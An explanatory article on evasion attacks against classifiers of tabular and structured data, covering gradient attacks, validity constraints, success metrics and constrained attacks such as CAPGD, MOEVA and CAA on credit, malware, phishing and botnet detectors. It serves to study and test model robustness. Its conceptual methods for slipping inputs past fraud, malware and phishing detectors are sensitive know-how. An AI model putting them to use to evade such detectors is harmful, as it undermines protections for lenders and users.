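# Semantics-preserving transformations in attacks on classifiers of structured data

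## Classifiers, evasion and inputs that are not images

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed set: a borrower will repay or default, a domain name is ordinary or malicious, a file is safe or harmful. An evasion attack changes an input after training so that the classifier gives it the wrong label. Most research on evasion has dealt with photographs, where an attacker can change every pixel slightly and still have a photograph. Loan records, domain names and executable files are harder to alter, because most small numerical changes to them produce something that could not exist or no longer works. Researchers who attack or test classifiers of such structured data therefore use semantics-preserving transformations, which are changes that preserve whatever makes the input's true label correct.

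### From a loan application to a prediction

In *URET*, an IBM Research toolkit for testing many kinds of classifiers, Eykholt, Lee and colleagues (2023) name the stages an input passes through. The object is the input before any processing. A feature extractor computes a list of numbers from it, called the feature vector, and the model makes its prediction from that vector alone.

A loan application shows what the extractor does. Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, started from 396,030 loans on Lending Club, an online platform that matches borrowers with lenders. Each object is one borrower's record, with 28 fields. Their extractor turns a loan term of 36 or 60 months into a 0 or a 1, and the platform's risk grades, which run from A1 to G5, into whole numbers from 1 to 35. It rescales income, debts and other continuous quantities so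 that the lowest value in the data becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. It drops the job title, which has too many distinct values and too many missing ones, and the issue date, which a lender would not have when deciding.

A one-hot encoding represents fields such as the purpose of the loan with one position for each possible category, putting a 1 in the position that applies and zeros elsewhere. Numbering the purposes 1, 2, 3 would take less space, but it would imply an order that the purposes don't have. Niewzwaag and colleagues trained three models on the resulting vectors, and each correctly classified between 82 and 83 percent of unaltered loans as "fully paid" or "charged off", the lender's term for a debt it has given up on.

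### What the attacker wants and knows

The US standards institute NIST (2025) places evasion at the deployment stage in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, where the model is fixed and the attacker controls only the inputs. Tampering with the training data is a separate family of attacks, called poisoning. NIST's history of evasion includes attacks on linear spam filters from 2004, so the idea did not begin with images. Two groups independently worked out how to use gradients for evasion nine years later.

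An untargeted attack tries to produce any wrong label, while a targeted attack tries to produce a specific one. With only two labels, the goals are the same for any single loan because only one label is wrong, but the direction still matters because people attack a credit model to be approved. Niewzwaag and colleagues aimed their gradient attacks at "fully paid", and the number of defaults predicted by their logistic regression fell from about 17,232 to 15,947. Random corruption, which pushed fields to their extremes without aiming for either label, raised the number.

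When a classifier has more than two labels, an attack can cause an error without producing the label the attacker wants. *Robust Classification of Financial Risk* (2018) used 421,095 LendingClub applications in seven grades, where a move to the neighbouring grade can change the interest rate by 2 to 5 percent. An untargeted attack that moves an applicant from grade B to grade F counts as a success even though it costs the applicant money. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) still uses the untargeted goal, partly on the ground that any error can disrupt a working system. That goal is reasonable for a stress test, but less so as a model of what applicants would do.

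Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture, parameters and training data. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, which may be probabilities or just labels. NIST says that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can easily send that many to an unguarded online service, but a loan applicant is very unlikely to submit that many applications. Grey-box attackers have partial knowledge. In finance, health care and security, it matters especially whether they know how the system turns objects into features. Few real attackers have white-box access, but testers assume it because it gives them the worst case.

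Full access to a model mainly gives an attacker the gradient. The model's loss is a number that grows as its output moves away from the correct label. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, and an attacker instead adjusts the input to increase it. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives, for each feature, the direction of change that raises the loss and how steeply it rises. For one loan, it might show that a slightly higher income helps the attacker, a slightly lower card balance helps twice as much, and the number of open accounts hardly matters. The attacker gets all of this from one calculation, instead of having to try the features one at a time.

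Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why very small changes to an input can be enough to mislead a classifier. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If each of *n* features moves by a small amount ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight, the model's score rises by ε × *m* × *n*, where *m* is the average absolute value of the weights. The change in score therefore grows with the number of features, even though no feature moves by more than ε. A colour picture 200 pixels on a side has 120,000 features. Random noise of the same size has little effect because its contributions mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear to be vulnerable in the same way.

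This accumulation is much smaller for a loan record. Niewzwaag and colleagues let their gradient attacks change only four continuous fields (income, debt-to-income ratio and two measures of revolving debt) because they reasoned that an applicant could not plausibly manipulate the others. With four terms in the sum instead of 120,000, each one probably has to change much more.

Attackers without white-box access to a classifier can train a surrogate model to imitate its answers, use the surrogate's gradient to alter an input, and then try that input on the target. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, did this to three classifiers of network traffic: TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, which come pretrained and take labelled rows as context for each prediction, and XGBoost, which combines decision trees. In most settings, changes based on the surrogate's gradient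 worked better than random noise of equal size. But the attack could change every feature, with no check that real traffic could have the resulting values. Nassiri and colleagues therefore describe the result as a weakness in the model's numerical input space, not as evidence about traffic that someone could send.

### Counting successes

Attack success rate is the share of attempted inputs that fool the model. Robust accuracy is the model's accuracy under attack. The two add up to 100 percent only when every attack starts from an input that the model classified correctly, as Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a review of 53 papers.

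In a hypothetical case, a model classifies 820 of 1,000 loan applications correctly, and an attack then causes it to misclassify 205 of those 820. The attack's success rate on the 820 is 25 percent. Accuracy under attack is 75 percent on the same 820 applications, but 61.5 percent on all 1,000. An experimenter who counts every wrong label after the attack as a success can report a success rate of 38.5 percent, which includes the 180 applications the model already got wrong.

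Nassiri and colleagues count only rows that the model originally classified correctly. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) reserve "attack success rate" for targeted attacks and report a separate misclassification rate. This is the share of all predictions that change, so it requires no true labels. Percentages reported without their definitions are therefore hard to compare across papers. Silva and colleagues also complain that experimenters often score altered records without checking whether they are possible, so an impossible record can count as a success.

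### The rule for images

The usual attack on an image *x* adds a list of changes *d*, one for each pixel value, and requires that ‖*d*‖ < ε. Here ‖*d*‖ is a norm, a single number that measures the size of the changes, and ε is the limit on that size. The L2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest single change, and L0 is the number of values changed. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) describe the attacker's task as finding the permitted *d* that raises the loss most.

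An attack exposes an error only if the right answer has stayed the same. Limiting the norm of the perturbation is a way to keep the answer the same without asking a person to check every altered picture. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which introduced the term "adversarial examples", rests on the premise that a small perturbation cannot change what kind of object a picture shows. Mądry and colleagues likewise choose their permitted set of perturbations to capture "perceptual similarity between images", and leave fuller notions of similarity to future research.

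This substitution is reasonable for pixels because each is a number on a bounded scale, usually 0 to 255, and a slightly different number is a slightly different shade. Goodfellow and colleagues add that an 8-bit image cannot record differences smaller than 1/255 of its range, so a classifier should not respond to them. Each pixel can also be changed on its own. Neighbouring pixels tend to look alike, but changing one never makes another invalid. The weakness that researchers found under this rule persists. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) again starts from pairs of pictures that look identical to a person, differ by a very small norm and receive different labels.

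### Three difficulties outside images

Eykholt and colleagues define the untargeted attack more generally as finding a *T* such that *F*(*T*(*x*)) ≠ *F*(*x*), where *F* is the model and *T* makes some small change. For images, *T*(*x*) is *x* + *d*. They name three difficulties in using this additive form for other inputs: non-differentiable feature extraction, inputs that mix types of value, and the need to preserve meaning or function.

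A gradient can pass backwards only through steps that respond smoothly to small changes, as the layers of a neural network do. Images need almost no feature extraction, because an image and its feature vector are both arrays of numbers. A loan record does need extraction, and that step is not smooth. The gradient might point towards lowering a risk grade from 12 to 11.6, but grade C2 is encoded as 12 and C1 as 11, and no small edit to the grade gives a value in between. Executable files are harder still, because their features (length, file type, imported libraries) are extracted by code that gradients cannot pass through. Attackers can approximate the gradient, but Eykholt and colleagues note that this requires a smooth substitute that closely resembles the real extractor. These obstacles do not protect the model, since several early defences for image classifiers also blocked gradients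 and failed once attackers learned to approximate the hidden gradients.

Norms such as L2 and L∞ measure differences between numbers, so they can't measure every change to a record that also contains categories. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) gives the example of a fraud detector with two features, the amount of a transaction and the device that sent it. A change from $200 to $201 is presumably small, but a change from an Android phone to an iPhone has no size under either norm.

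Distances between one-hot encoded categories do not reflect how similar the categories are. Suppose the purpose of a loan can be car, medical or small business, and an attacker changes medical, (0,1,0), to car, (1,0,0). The difference is (1,−1,0), so the L2 distance is √2, or about 1.41. Every other switch between two categories in a one-hot field gives the same distance, however similar or different a lender would consider them. Silva and colleagues instead count changed positions for categorical fields, which gives 2 for every switch and so has the same defect.

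A distance of 1.41 is also very large compared with changes in the numerical fields. When those all lie between 0 and 1, an attacker could move both income and card balance from the lowest value in the data to the highest and cover the same distance. He, Stevens and colleagues (2025) write in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* that attackers must therefore either severely restrict changes of category or allow disproportionately large changes overall. Under L∞, every switch of category has size 1. Any limit below 1, such as the 0.1 that Niewzwaag and colleagues used for two of their attacks, would rule out all switches, while a limit of 1 would let every numerical field take any value in its range.

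Even among numeric features, a change of 0.1 after scaling represents different amounts. Incomes in the Lending Club data range from 0 to $8,706,582, so 0.1 is about $870,000. The number of open credit accounts goes up to 90, so 0.1 is nine accounts. Niewzwaag and colleagues filtered out implausible values before scaling, which may have lowered the income figure, but the dollar value of 0.1 still depends on the highest income left in the data.

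Even with a better distance measure, a small change to an input can change the correct answer. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant whose status changes from "employed" to "unemployed". Only one field has changed, but the applicant is now a worse risk, so the model is correct to reject the application and the attacker has found no error. With programs, the concern is function, because removing part of a malicious file to make it look harmless may stop the file from doing what its author wanted.

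The similarity limit can also be too strict. Kireev and colleagues observe that a fraudster who gets $2,000 past the detector instead of $200 has made a glaring change and gained by it. They would replace similarity with what the change costs the attacker, and they also allow the true label to change. Allowing the label to change makes little practical difference for fraud, since a payment from a stolen card is fraudulent whichever phone sends it. It matters much more for credit, because a borrower who pays down a debt to qualify for a loan really is a better risk, and it seems odd to call that an attack.

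Eykholt and colleagues keep the requirement and change *T* instead. Their *T* applies permitted changes, such as swapping one category for another or replacing a letter in a domain name. They call the software component that defines the permitted changes for one type of value an input transformer. Input transformers are unrelated to the transformer, the neural network architecture behind large language models, but both can appear in one experiment. One of the three credit models that Niewzwaag and colleagues tested uses that architecture. Users can write their own input transformers, and Eykholt and colleagues state that the altered inputs will then be semantically correct according to the user's definition. A user who permits the change from "employed" to "unemployed" will therefore still count correct rejections as successful attacks.

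## What a valid change must preserve

In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) collected requirements scattered through earlier research into four constraints on changes to an input: available transformations, preserved semantics, plausibility and robustness to preprocessing. They mean the list to cover every kind of object, although their experiments concern Android apps. An attacker may apply several changes in a row, but the sequence is valid only if it satisfies all four constraints.

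### The four constraints

The available transformations are the changes that the attacker can make by adding, removing or editing parts of the object. On a loan application, the borrower chooses the stated purpose, but the platform assigns the risk grade, so the borrower cannot change the grade even slightly.

A change preserves semantics if the altered object agrees with the original on whatever the experimenter has chosen to keep. Pierazzi and colleagues define this with a suite of automated tests. Two objects are equivalent with respect to the suite if every test gives the same result for both. For a program, a typical test supplies an input and checks that both versions produce the same output.

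A change is plausible if an analyst who inspects the altered object would believe that it is an ordinary member of its domain. Source code, for example, should look as though a person wrote it. One study of an attack on software that guesses a program's author surveyed developers to find out whether the altered code met this standard. Because plausibility depends on human judgement, it is more subjective than equivalence and usually harder to check automatically.

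Robustness to preprocessing means that an attack still works after the system has processed the object for the model. A system may compress images, filter noise out of recordings or strip unused code out of programs, and any of these steps could undo an attack. The formal requirement is *A*(*T*(*x*)) = *T*(*x*), where *A* is the preprocessing step, *x* the original object and *T* the attacker's sequence of changes, so preprocessing must leave the altered object exactly as it was. That seems stricter than necessary. Suppose a lender rounds every income to the nearest $100 before scoring. Most honest applications would fail the requirement because rounding changes them. An applicant who reports $52,340 instead of $48,900 would also fail, even if the model would approve the loan at both $52,340 and the rounded figure of $52,300.

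This constraint also has less to do with validity than the others. If a filter removes the detail that fooled the model, the attack is weak, but the object can still be genuine, working and ordinary. Pierazzi and colleagues mention a detector of malicious PDF files that had come to rely heavily on the presence of font objects, a poor guide to whether a file is harmful. The defender can easily remove such a feature from the detector, so an attack that depends on it is unlikely to work against the next version.

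### Why tests stand in for equivalence

Pierazzi and colleagues define equivalence through tests because no procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two behave identically. For any program *P*, we can build one program that runs *P* with its output suppressed and then prints "done", and another that runs forever and prints nothing. These two behave identically exactly when *P* never finishes. A procedure that could always decide equivalence could therefore also decide whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

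Turing's result rules out a general method, but particular cases can still be easy. Adding a comment to a program's source code does not change what the program does, which is clear without running it. Researchers who restrict themselves to changes of this kind say that their changes preserve semantics "by construction". Pierazzi and colleagues did this in their attack on Android malware detectors, using additions that should never affect what an app does. They also ran what they called a smoke test, installing and starting the altered apps on an emulator, but acknowledged that it could not explore every path through an app.

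Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026), in *DroidBreaker*, retested that attack with stricter checks. After they repaired one fault in the attack's software, all 100 altered apps installed, but none of the 50 they ran worked. After they repaired another, all 50 ran without fatal errors. They then recorded each app's calls to selected system functions during a few minutes of automated use and compared them with the unaltered app's calls. Only 32 of the 50 passed this comparison according to the paper's table, or 38 according to its text.

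Scano and colleagues were presenting a rival attack. They also used a phone with a later version of Android, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, installation looks like very weak evidence that an app works. The team also tested apps from another published attack, ADE. All 100 installed, but only 20 of the 50 they ran had no fatal errors, and 8 made the same calls as the originals.

Comparing function calls is also a partial test. Scano and colleagues check that the functions called by the original app also appear in the altered app's record, so an altered app that called them all with the wrong data might pass. They note that harmful activity often runs in the background, where neither the screen nor the system's log shows it. No test suite can cover every input. A calendar program and an altered copy could agree on every date tested but differ on 29 February.

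Tests can also reject a valid object. *Tarallo* (2025), a study of attacks on detectors that watch programs run, describes executing the original and altered versions five times each, because a working program may behave differently from one run to the next. With a single comparison, that variation could look like damage. Measuring tools can also cause false failures. Four of the 50 apps that Scano and colleagues ran from their own attack failed the comparison of function calls, and in two of those cases the recording tool had been unable to reconstruct the calls.

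### Four claims in one word

Calling an altered object valid may mean that it is well formed, that it works, that its true label has not changed, or that an expert would accept it. An object can meet any one of these criteria and fail another.

The Android apps that installed and then crashed were well formed but did not work. A loan application changed from "employed" to "unemployed" is well formed and the lender can still process it, but its true label may be different. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe an applicant whose reported income goes up slightly. The applicant's risk category, and so the true label, may well stay the same, but a loan officer could become suspicious if the new income no longer fits the applicant's job or declared expenses.

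The four claims can't be ranked so that each one implies those below it, though. An application from an unemployed person looks ordinary, so an expert would probably accept the record whose label has changed. An expert might also overlook a debt total that exceeds the sum of the individual debts by $10, although that record is malformed.

Researchers often use one check as evidence for several of these claims. Pierazzi and colleagues tabulate how ten earlier attacks, on everything from photographs to Windows programs, meet their four constraints. For photographs, a limit on the perturbation's norm serves as evidence of both preserved semantics and plausibility. For PDF files, the evidence of plausibility is that a PDF reader can still open the file, which shows only that the file is well formed. Similarly, they support the plausibility of their own attack partly by noting that the altered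 apps install and start. Neither check involves human judgement, even though they define plausibility by how the object looks to a person.

Most published attacks on tabular models come with some evidence that the altered record could exist, but none that the model should have given it the same answer. Of the 53 studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, 44 dealt with feasibility, meaning whether the altered record obeys the rules of its domain. Eleven dealt with plausibility, and only six with the preservation of meaning, which the reviewers define as keeping the original class label. A few studies used "semantics" to mean correlations between fields. Two treated rounding whole-number fields and keeping values within their usual range as enough for plausibility.

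### When the correct answer changes

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found that researchers were using three different definitions of a successful attack. Write *F* for the model, *c* for the true label, *x* for the original and *x*′ for the altered input. The definitions differ in what they compare the model's new answer with:

- prediction change: *F*(*x*′) ≠ *F*(*x*), so the model's answer has changed;
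- corrupted instance: *F*(*x*′) ≠ *c*(*x*), so the new answer is wrong for the original input;
- error region: *F*(*x*′) ≠ *c*(*x*′), so the new answer is wrong for the altered input.

The table applies them to a hypothetical applicant whose employment field changes, where approval is the right answer for someone who would repay.

| Model's decision, before and after | What the applicant would do, before and after | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
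|---|---|---|---|---|
| approve, reject | repay, repay | success | success | success |
| approve, reject | repay, default | success | success | no success |
| approve, approve | repay, default | no success | no success | success |
| reject, approve | repay, repay | success | no success | no success |

The prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions both count an attack as successful when the model correctly rejects a loan applicant who has just lost their job. If the model overlooks the job loss and approves the loan, both definitions count the attack as a failure. A lender who trained a model to resist attacks under either definition could therefore teach it to ignore unemployment.

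All three definitions agree if the model classified the original input correctly and the change preserves its true label. Diochnos and colleagues call the second condition "truth proximity". They note that it holds in some natural settings, such as images that look alike to people, but not in general, so they recommend the error-region definition. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) instead uses the corrupted-instance definition and points out that researchers usually have no labels for altered inputs, so they cannot measure the error region.

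Altered images have no labels of their own, so attacks on image classifiers limit the size of the change and assume that the original label still applies. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) states this assumption openly. A person can check it by looking at the altered image, but nobody can check the label of an altered loan application in this way. The label "fully paid" records what happened to an actual loan, and the altered application never became one. An economist could estimate how much unemployment raises the risk of default, but that estimate would be another prediction and could be wrong in the same way as the lender's.

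### Bots, race and gender

A change can also preserve the true label regardless of its size. In *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees*, Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues (2018) attacked a classifier that detects Twitter bots from statistics such as the number of tweets and replies. They observe that a bot account remains a bot however its statistics change, whereas enough changes to a picture can turn it into a picture of something else. Whether an account is a bot depends on who or what operates it, and its statistics are only evidence of that.

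A change that preserves the label may still be impossible to make. In a simplified example, Kulynych and colleagues let the attacker raise or lower the age of an account by one day at a time, at the same cost in either direction. An attacker can make an account older by waiting but cannot make an existing account younger, although they could open a new one. The change in the employment example is more feasible, since people do lose their jobs, but it is less clear that the label would stay the same.

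In their mortgage experiment, Eykholt and colleagues let their toolkit edit fields that included race, gender and age. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that anyone who studies a set of attack rules for security reasons should give at least one realistic situation in which the rules would apply. For the race field, that would have to be an applicant misreporting their race to a lender whose model uses it. This is conceivable, but the lender's conduct would be the more serious problem, since US law forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex.

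The same edit makes much more sense as a fairness test. If changing only the race field changes the decision, the model uses race directly. If the decision stays the same, the model may still use race indirectly, by inferring it from the neighbourhood or another unchanged field.

Whether the changed decision is also an error depends on what the true label is meant to represent. If it represents what a particular lender would have decided, and that lender discriminated, then the true label changes along with the race field and the model's prediction is correct. If it represents what a fair lender would decide, the label stays the same and the model is wrong. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, defines adversarial examples by their deviation from a standard of correct behaviour, and treats human labels as only an approximation to that standard. Past mortgage decisions may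 be a poor approximation, and an experimenter who uses them as the standard could not detect this kind of unfairness as an error.

### Whether the model is at fault

Experimenters usually count a misclassified valid input as an error of the model. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. The recorded label of the original object is correct.
2. The altered object could exist, and the attacker could produce it.
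3. The change leaves the true label as it was.
4. The model gives the altered object a different label.
5. A better model with the same information would have answered correctly.

The model's answer is wrong if the recorded label is correct, the change preserves that label, and the model gives a different answer. The other two premises are meant to show that the wrong answer matters and that the model is at fault. Each of the five premises can be disputed.

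Recorded labels are sometimes educated guesses. People labelled the Twitter accounts as bots or humans by hand. Pierazzi and colleagues used VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus products. They counted an app as malware if at least four scanners had flagged it and as harmless if none had. Discarding the apps in between probably removed many doubtful cases, but the labels still come from other detectors, which may share blind spots. Repayment records are much more reliable, at least for loans that lenders actually made.

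Whether the attacker can produce the object is hard to establish from the data alone. Thousands of records with longer credit histories may exist, but an applicant can't lengthen theirs by next week. For programs, the difficulty is practical, as the retested Android apps show. If the altered program doesn't run, the model has mislabelled something harmless.

The most disputed requirement is that the true label stay unchanged. Kireev and colleagues reject it for tabular data, calling it counterproductive, because an attacker who achieves the goal with a possible input and within budget is a threat whether or not the true label changes. This is persuasive as a security argument, but it does not show that the model made an error. By their definition, a borrower who pays down a debt to qualify for a loan could count as a successful attacker even though the model made no mistake.

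The experimenter can read the model's new label directly, so nobody is likely to dispute it. One can still object that a model is usually only one part of a system. A preprocessing step may remove the alteration, or an analyst may notice something odd and overrule the prediction. In such cases the model is still wrong, but the system gives the right answer. Plausibility and robustness to preprocessing therefore matter mainly because they affect how much harm an error does, and they have little bearing on whether the model has made one.

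There may also be no better model. Two Twitter accounts, one run by a person and one by software, can have identical statistics. A classifier that uses only those statistics must give both accounts the same label, so it will be wrong about one of them. An attacker who copies all of a real user's statistics has exposed a limit of the features, which retraining on the same features can't remove. Lenders face the same problem without any attacker, because two applicants with identical records may behave differently later. The objection is weaker when a small edit changes the decision and the altered record still looks much more like a bot's than a person's.

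A more general objection is that "valid" often means valid by the evaluator's own definition. An experimenter with looser rules will find more attacks than one with strict rules, and both can truthfully say that every attack they counted was valid. All the ADE apps pass if the test is installation, but most fail if the test is behaviour. The four constraints do not remove this freedom, since the experimenter still chooses the transformations, the tests, the judges of plausibility and the preprocessing steps.

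Researchers still need some definition of a valid change, and writing it down lets other people check it. Scano and colleagues needed the earlier researchers' description of their smoke test to show that apps that passed it did not behave like the originals. Written rules help less when an experimenter reports that a model withstood every valid attack, because that result covers only the changes on the experimenter's list, and a real attacker can try others.

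## Rules that keep a record well formed

Being well formed is the easiest of the four meanings of "valid" to check automatically. For tabular data, the experimenter writes down rules that genuine records obey and tests each altered record against them. Dyrmishi and colleagues sort these rules into three types: which fields may change, which values each field may take, and how fields depend on one another.

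### Three families of rule

Mutability rules list the fields that an attacker cannot change. Some of these fields record fixed facts, such as a blood group or a date of birth, and others are under someone else's control. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy prepared a version of the Lending Club data with 47 features and froze 19 that the platform controls. A mutability rule can also limit the direction of a change. In their network traffic data, an attacker may increase the number of connections but not reduce it, so the rule has to compare the new value with the original.

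Each structural rule sets the type and range of a single field. An age might be a whole number from 0 to 120, and a one-hot field contains a single 1. Experimenters often take the ranges from data. Simonetto and colleagues limited each Lending Club field to values between the lowest and highest in the training loans. This excludes any borrower who earns more than the highest earner in the data, although such a borrower could exist.

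Dependency constraints link several fields. Some follow from definitions. A web address contains its host name, so the host name cannot be longer than the address. Others come from technical standards. A packet in the network data carries at most 1,500 bytes, so the number of bytes divided by the number of packets cannot exceed 1,500.

Simonetto and colleagues write all such rules in a small grammar. A simple rule compares two expressions using =, ≠, <, ≤, > or ≥. Each expression combines constants, current field values and original field values by ordinary arithmetic. Simple rules can be joined into longer ones with "and" and "or". For example, a Lending Club loan must run for 36 or 60 months, and the borrower cannot have more open accounts than total accounts.

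### Ways to enforce the rules

Masking enforces mutability by setting the change to zero in every fixed field. Clipping moves an out-of-range value to the nearest limit, so an age of 124 becomes 120. Rounding turns 43.7 accounts into 44. All three take almost no computation because they treat each field separately, but this also means they can break dependencies between fields. For example, shares of 33.4, 33.3 and 33.3 percent add up to 100, but they round to 33, 33 and 33, which add up to 99.

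Enforcing a dependency requires considering several fields together. One option is to turn each rule into a penalty that is zero when the record obeys the rule and grows with the size of the violation. For example, if *a* is the number of open accounts and *b* is the total number, the rule *a* ≤ *b* becomes the penalty max(0, *a* − *b*). A record with 12 open accounts but only 10 in total has a penalty of max(0, 2) = 2. With 8 open accounts and 10 in total, the penalty is max(0, −2) = 0, and widening the gap would not lower it further.

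An equation *a* = *b* becomes the penalty |*a* − *b*|. The penalty for rules joined by "and" is the sum of their penalties, and for rules joined by "or" it is the smallest one. If the permitted loan terms are 36 and 60 months, a 48-month loan is 12 months from both, so its penalty is 12. If the same record also lists 12 open accounts but only 10 accounts in total, that adds 2, for a total penalty of 14.

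The attack subtracts the total penalty from the loss it is trying to raise. The gradient of the penalty pushes *a* down and *b* up as long as *a* exceeds *b*. This discourages violations but does not prevent them, because a large rise in the loss can outweigh a small penalty. The penalty also depends on the units of each field. Unless the experimenter rescales the fields or weights the rules, a debt that is off by $1,000 adds 1,000 to the penalty, while two surplus accounts add 2.

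Repair recomputes a dependent field from the fields that determine it. Eykholt and colleagues' toolkit also does this, using functions its users write. Projection moves the whole record to the nearest point that obeys the rules. Rejection checks the finished record and discards it if it breaks any rule, as the TabularBench benchmark does. Every record counted as a success then obeys the listed rules, but very few records may remain. In *CaFA*, Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) ran a standard gradient attack on a detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. Only 3.3 percent of the altered records obeyed the rules before any correction.

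### One record worked by hand

A hypothetical borrower has a mortgage debt of 90,000, a card debt of 5,000 and a total debt of 95,000. The dependency constraint is total = mortgage + card. An attack changes only the card debt, lowering it to 4,000. The parts now add up to 94,000 but the recorded total is still 95,000, so the penalty is |95,000 − 94,000| = 1,000.

| Version of the record | Mortgage | Card | Total | Penalty |
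|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 90,000 | 5,000 | 95,000 | 0 |
| after the attack's change | 90,000 | 4,000 | 95,000 | 1,000 |
| after repair of the total | 90,000 | 4,000 | 94,000 | 0 |
| after projection instead | 90,333 | 4,333 | 94,667 | 0 |
| after projection with the mortgage fixed | 90,000 | 4,500 | 94,500 | 0 |

Rejection would discard the broken record. Repair recomputes the total as $94,000 and keeps the attack's full change. Projection finds the closest record that satisfies the equation, which spreads the $1,000 discrepancy equally over the three fields (the table rounds to the nearest dollar). This undoes a third of the reduction in card debt and adds $333 to the mortgage. The new record satisfies the equation, but no applicant would take on extra mortgage debt for this purpose. If a mutability rule fixes the mortgage, projection splits the discrepancy between the other two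 fields and undoes half of the reduction.

Repair makes the change larger. The attack altered one field by 1,000, but the repaired record differs from the original by 1,000 in each of two fields. This raises the L2 distance from 1,000 to about 1,414, which may exceed the attack's limit. Scaling both changes down by the same factor reduces the distance and keeps the sum correct. A ratio such as debt divided by income would generally need to be repaired again after this scaling if both debt and income had changed.

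The order of repairs matters too. Suppose the borrower earns 47,500 and the record includes the ratio of total debt to income, originally 2. If a program recomputes the ratio before it corrects the total, the ratio stays at 2 instead of changing to about 1.98.

The model's input includes the repaired total as well as the new card debt. If the model gives weight to total debt, the repair could help the attack or undo its effect. An attack that repairs records only at the end may therefore produce a record that the model no longer misclassifies.

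### CAPGD, MOEVA and CAA

Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard gradient attack on images, repeatedly moves the input a small step in the direction that raises the loss and pulls it back whenever it exceeds the permitted distance. An earlier attack called CPGD added penalties for broken rules, but it performed poorly. When Simonetto and colleagues ran it on the Lending Club data, it did not lower the accuracy of any of their five models.

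CAPGD replaces CPGD, which was suspected of using badly chosen step sizes and getting stuck among invalid records. CAPGD halves its step when progress stalls and carries over part of the previous step's direction. It runs once from the original record and once from a random point nearby. After each step, it repairs equations by recomputing the field on the left-hand side from the expression on the right. This doesn't guarantee that the record obeys the other dependency constraints, so CAPGD still needs the penalties.

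Simonetto and colleagues tested how much repair contributes by running their attack without it. On the Lending Club data, the accuracy of TabNet, a neural network for tables, was 6.3 percent under the full attack and 30.4 percent under the attack without repair. Removing repair made no clear difference on the phishing and hospital data. Their example phishing rules are inequalities and if-then rules, to which this kind of repair does not apply.

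MOEVA is a genetic algorithm. It keeps a population of altered copies of one record, combines and randomly changes them to produce new ones, and passes the best on to the next generation. It scores each copy by how close the model is to misclassifying it, how far it is from the original, and how badly it breaks the rules. MOEVA uses only the model's output probabilities and needs no gradient, so it also works on decision trees. It cut the accuracy of an XGBoost model on the Lending Club data from 68.3 to 9.1 percent.

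Simonetto and colleagues let MOEVA produce 100 new copies in each of 100 generations, so attacking a single record takes about 10,000 queries. Treating rules as one objective among three can also hurt the attack. Against one Lending Club model, ten times as many generations made the attack slightly less successful, apparently because the algorithm discarded valid copies that already fooled the model in favour of copies that scored better on another objective. A population ten times larger fixed this but took 3.4 times as long.

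Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) runs CAPGD first and uses MOEVA only on the records where CAPGD fails. In a final check, an altered record counts as a success only if it obeys every rule, stays within the distance limit and receives the wrong label. Otherwise the experimenters count the model as correct on that record.

They attacked only records from the class that matters most in each dataset: phishing addresses, loans that borrowers failed to repay, intensive-care patients who died, and traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers). The table gives the lowest and highest percentages of these records that the five models still classified correctly.

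| Data | Features | Dependency constraints | No attack | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | 63 | 14 | 92.5–94.4 | 10.9–72.6 | 17.5–58.2 | 8.9–58.0 |
| Lending Club loans | 47 | 10 | 66.4–69.5 | 0.2–55.5 | 0.8–55.4 | 0.0–53.6 |
| Intensive-care patients | 186 | 30 | 72.3–79.7 | 10.2–65.1 | 13.9–68.8 | 5.3–63.8 |
| Botnet traffic | 756 | 360 | 95.1–97.8 | 95.1–97.8 | 0.0–95.3 | 0.0–95.3 |

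CAA left the model with the lowest accuracy, or tied for it, in 19 of the 20 pairings of model and dataset. It was also faster than MOEVA wherever CAPGD succeeded on many of the records. Against one phishing model it took 17 seconds, compared with 75 for MOEVA alone. On the botnet data CAPGD never succeeded, so running it first only added time, and CAA took roughly 8 to 16 percent longer than MOEVA.

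Each botnet rule is simple. Of the 360, 324 only require that one statistic not exceed another, for example that a minimum not exceed a maximum. But a record must satisfy all the rules at once. If it had an independent 99 percent chance of satisfying each of the 324, it would satisfy them all only about 4 percent of the time. Simonetto and colleagues reran CAPGD with only random subsets of these 324 rules. TabNet's accuracy against the attack was 43.0 percent with a tenth of the rules, 84.5 percent with half and 95.3 percent with all 324.

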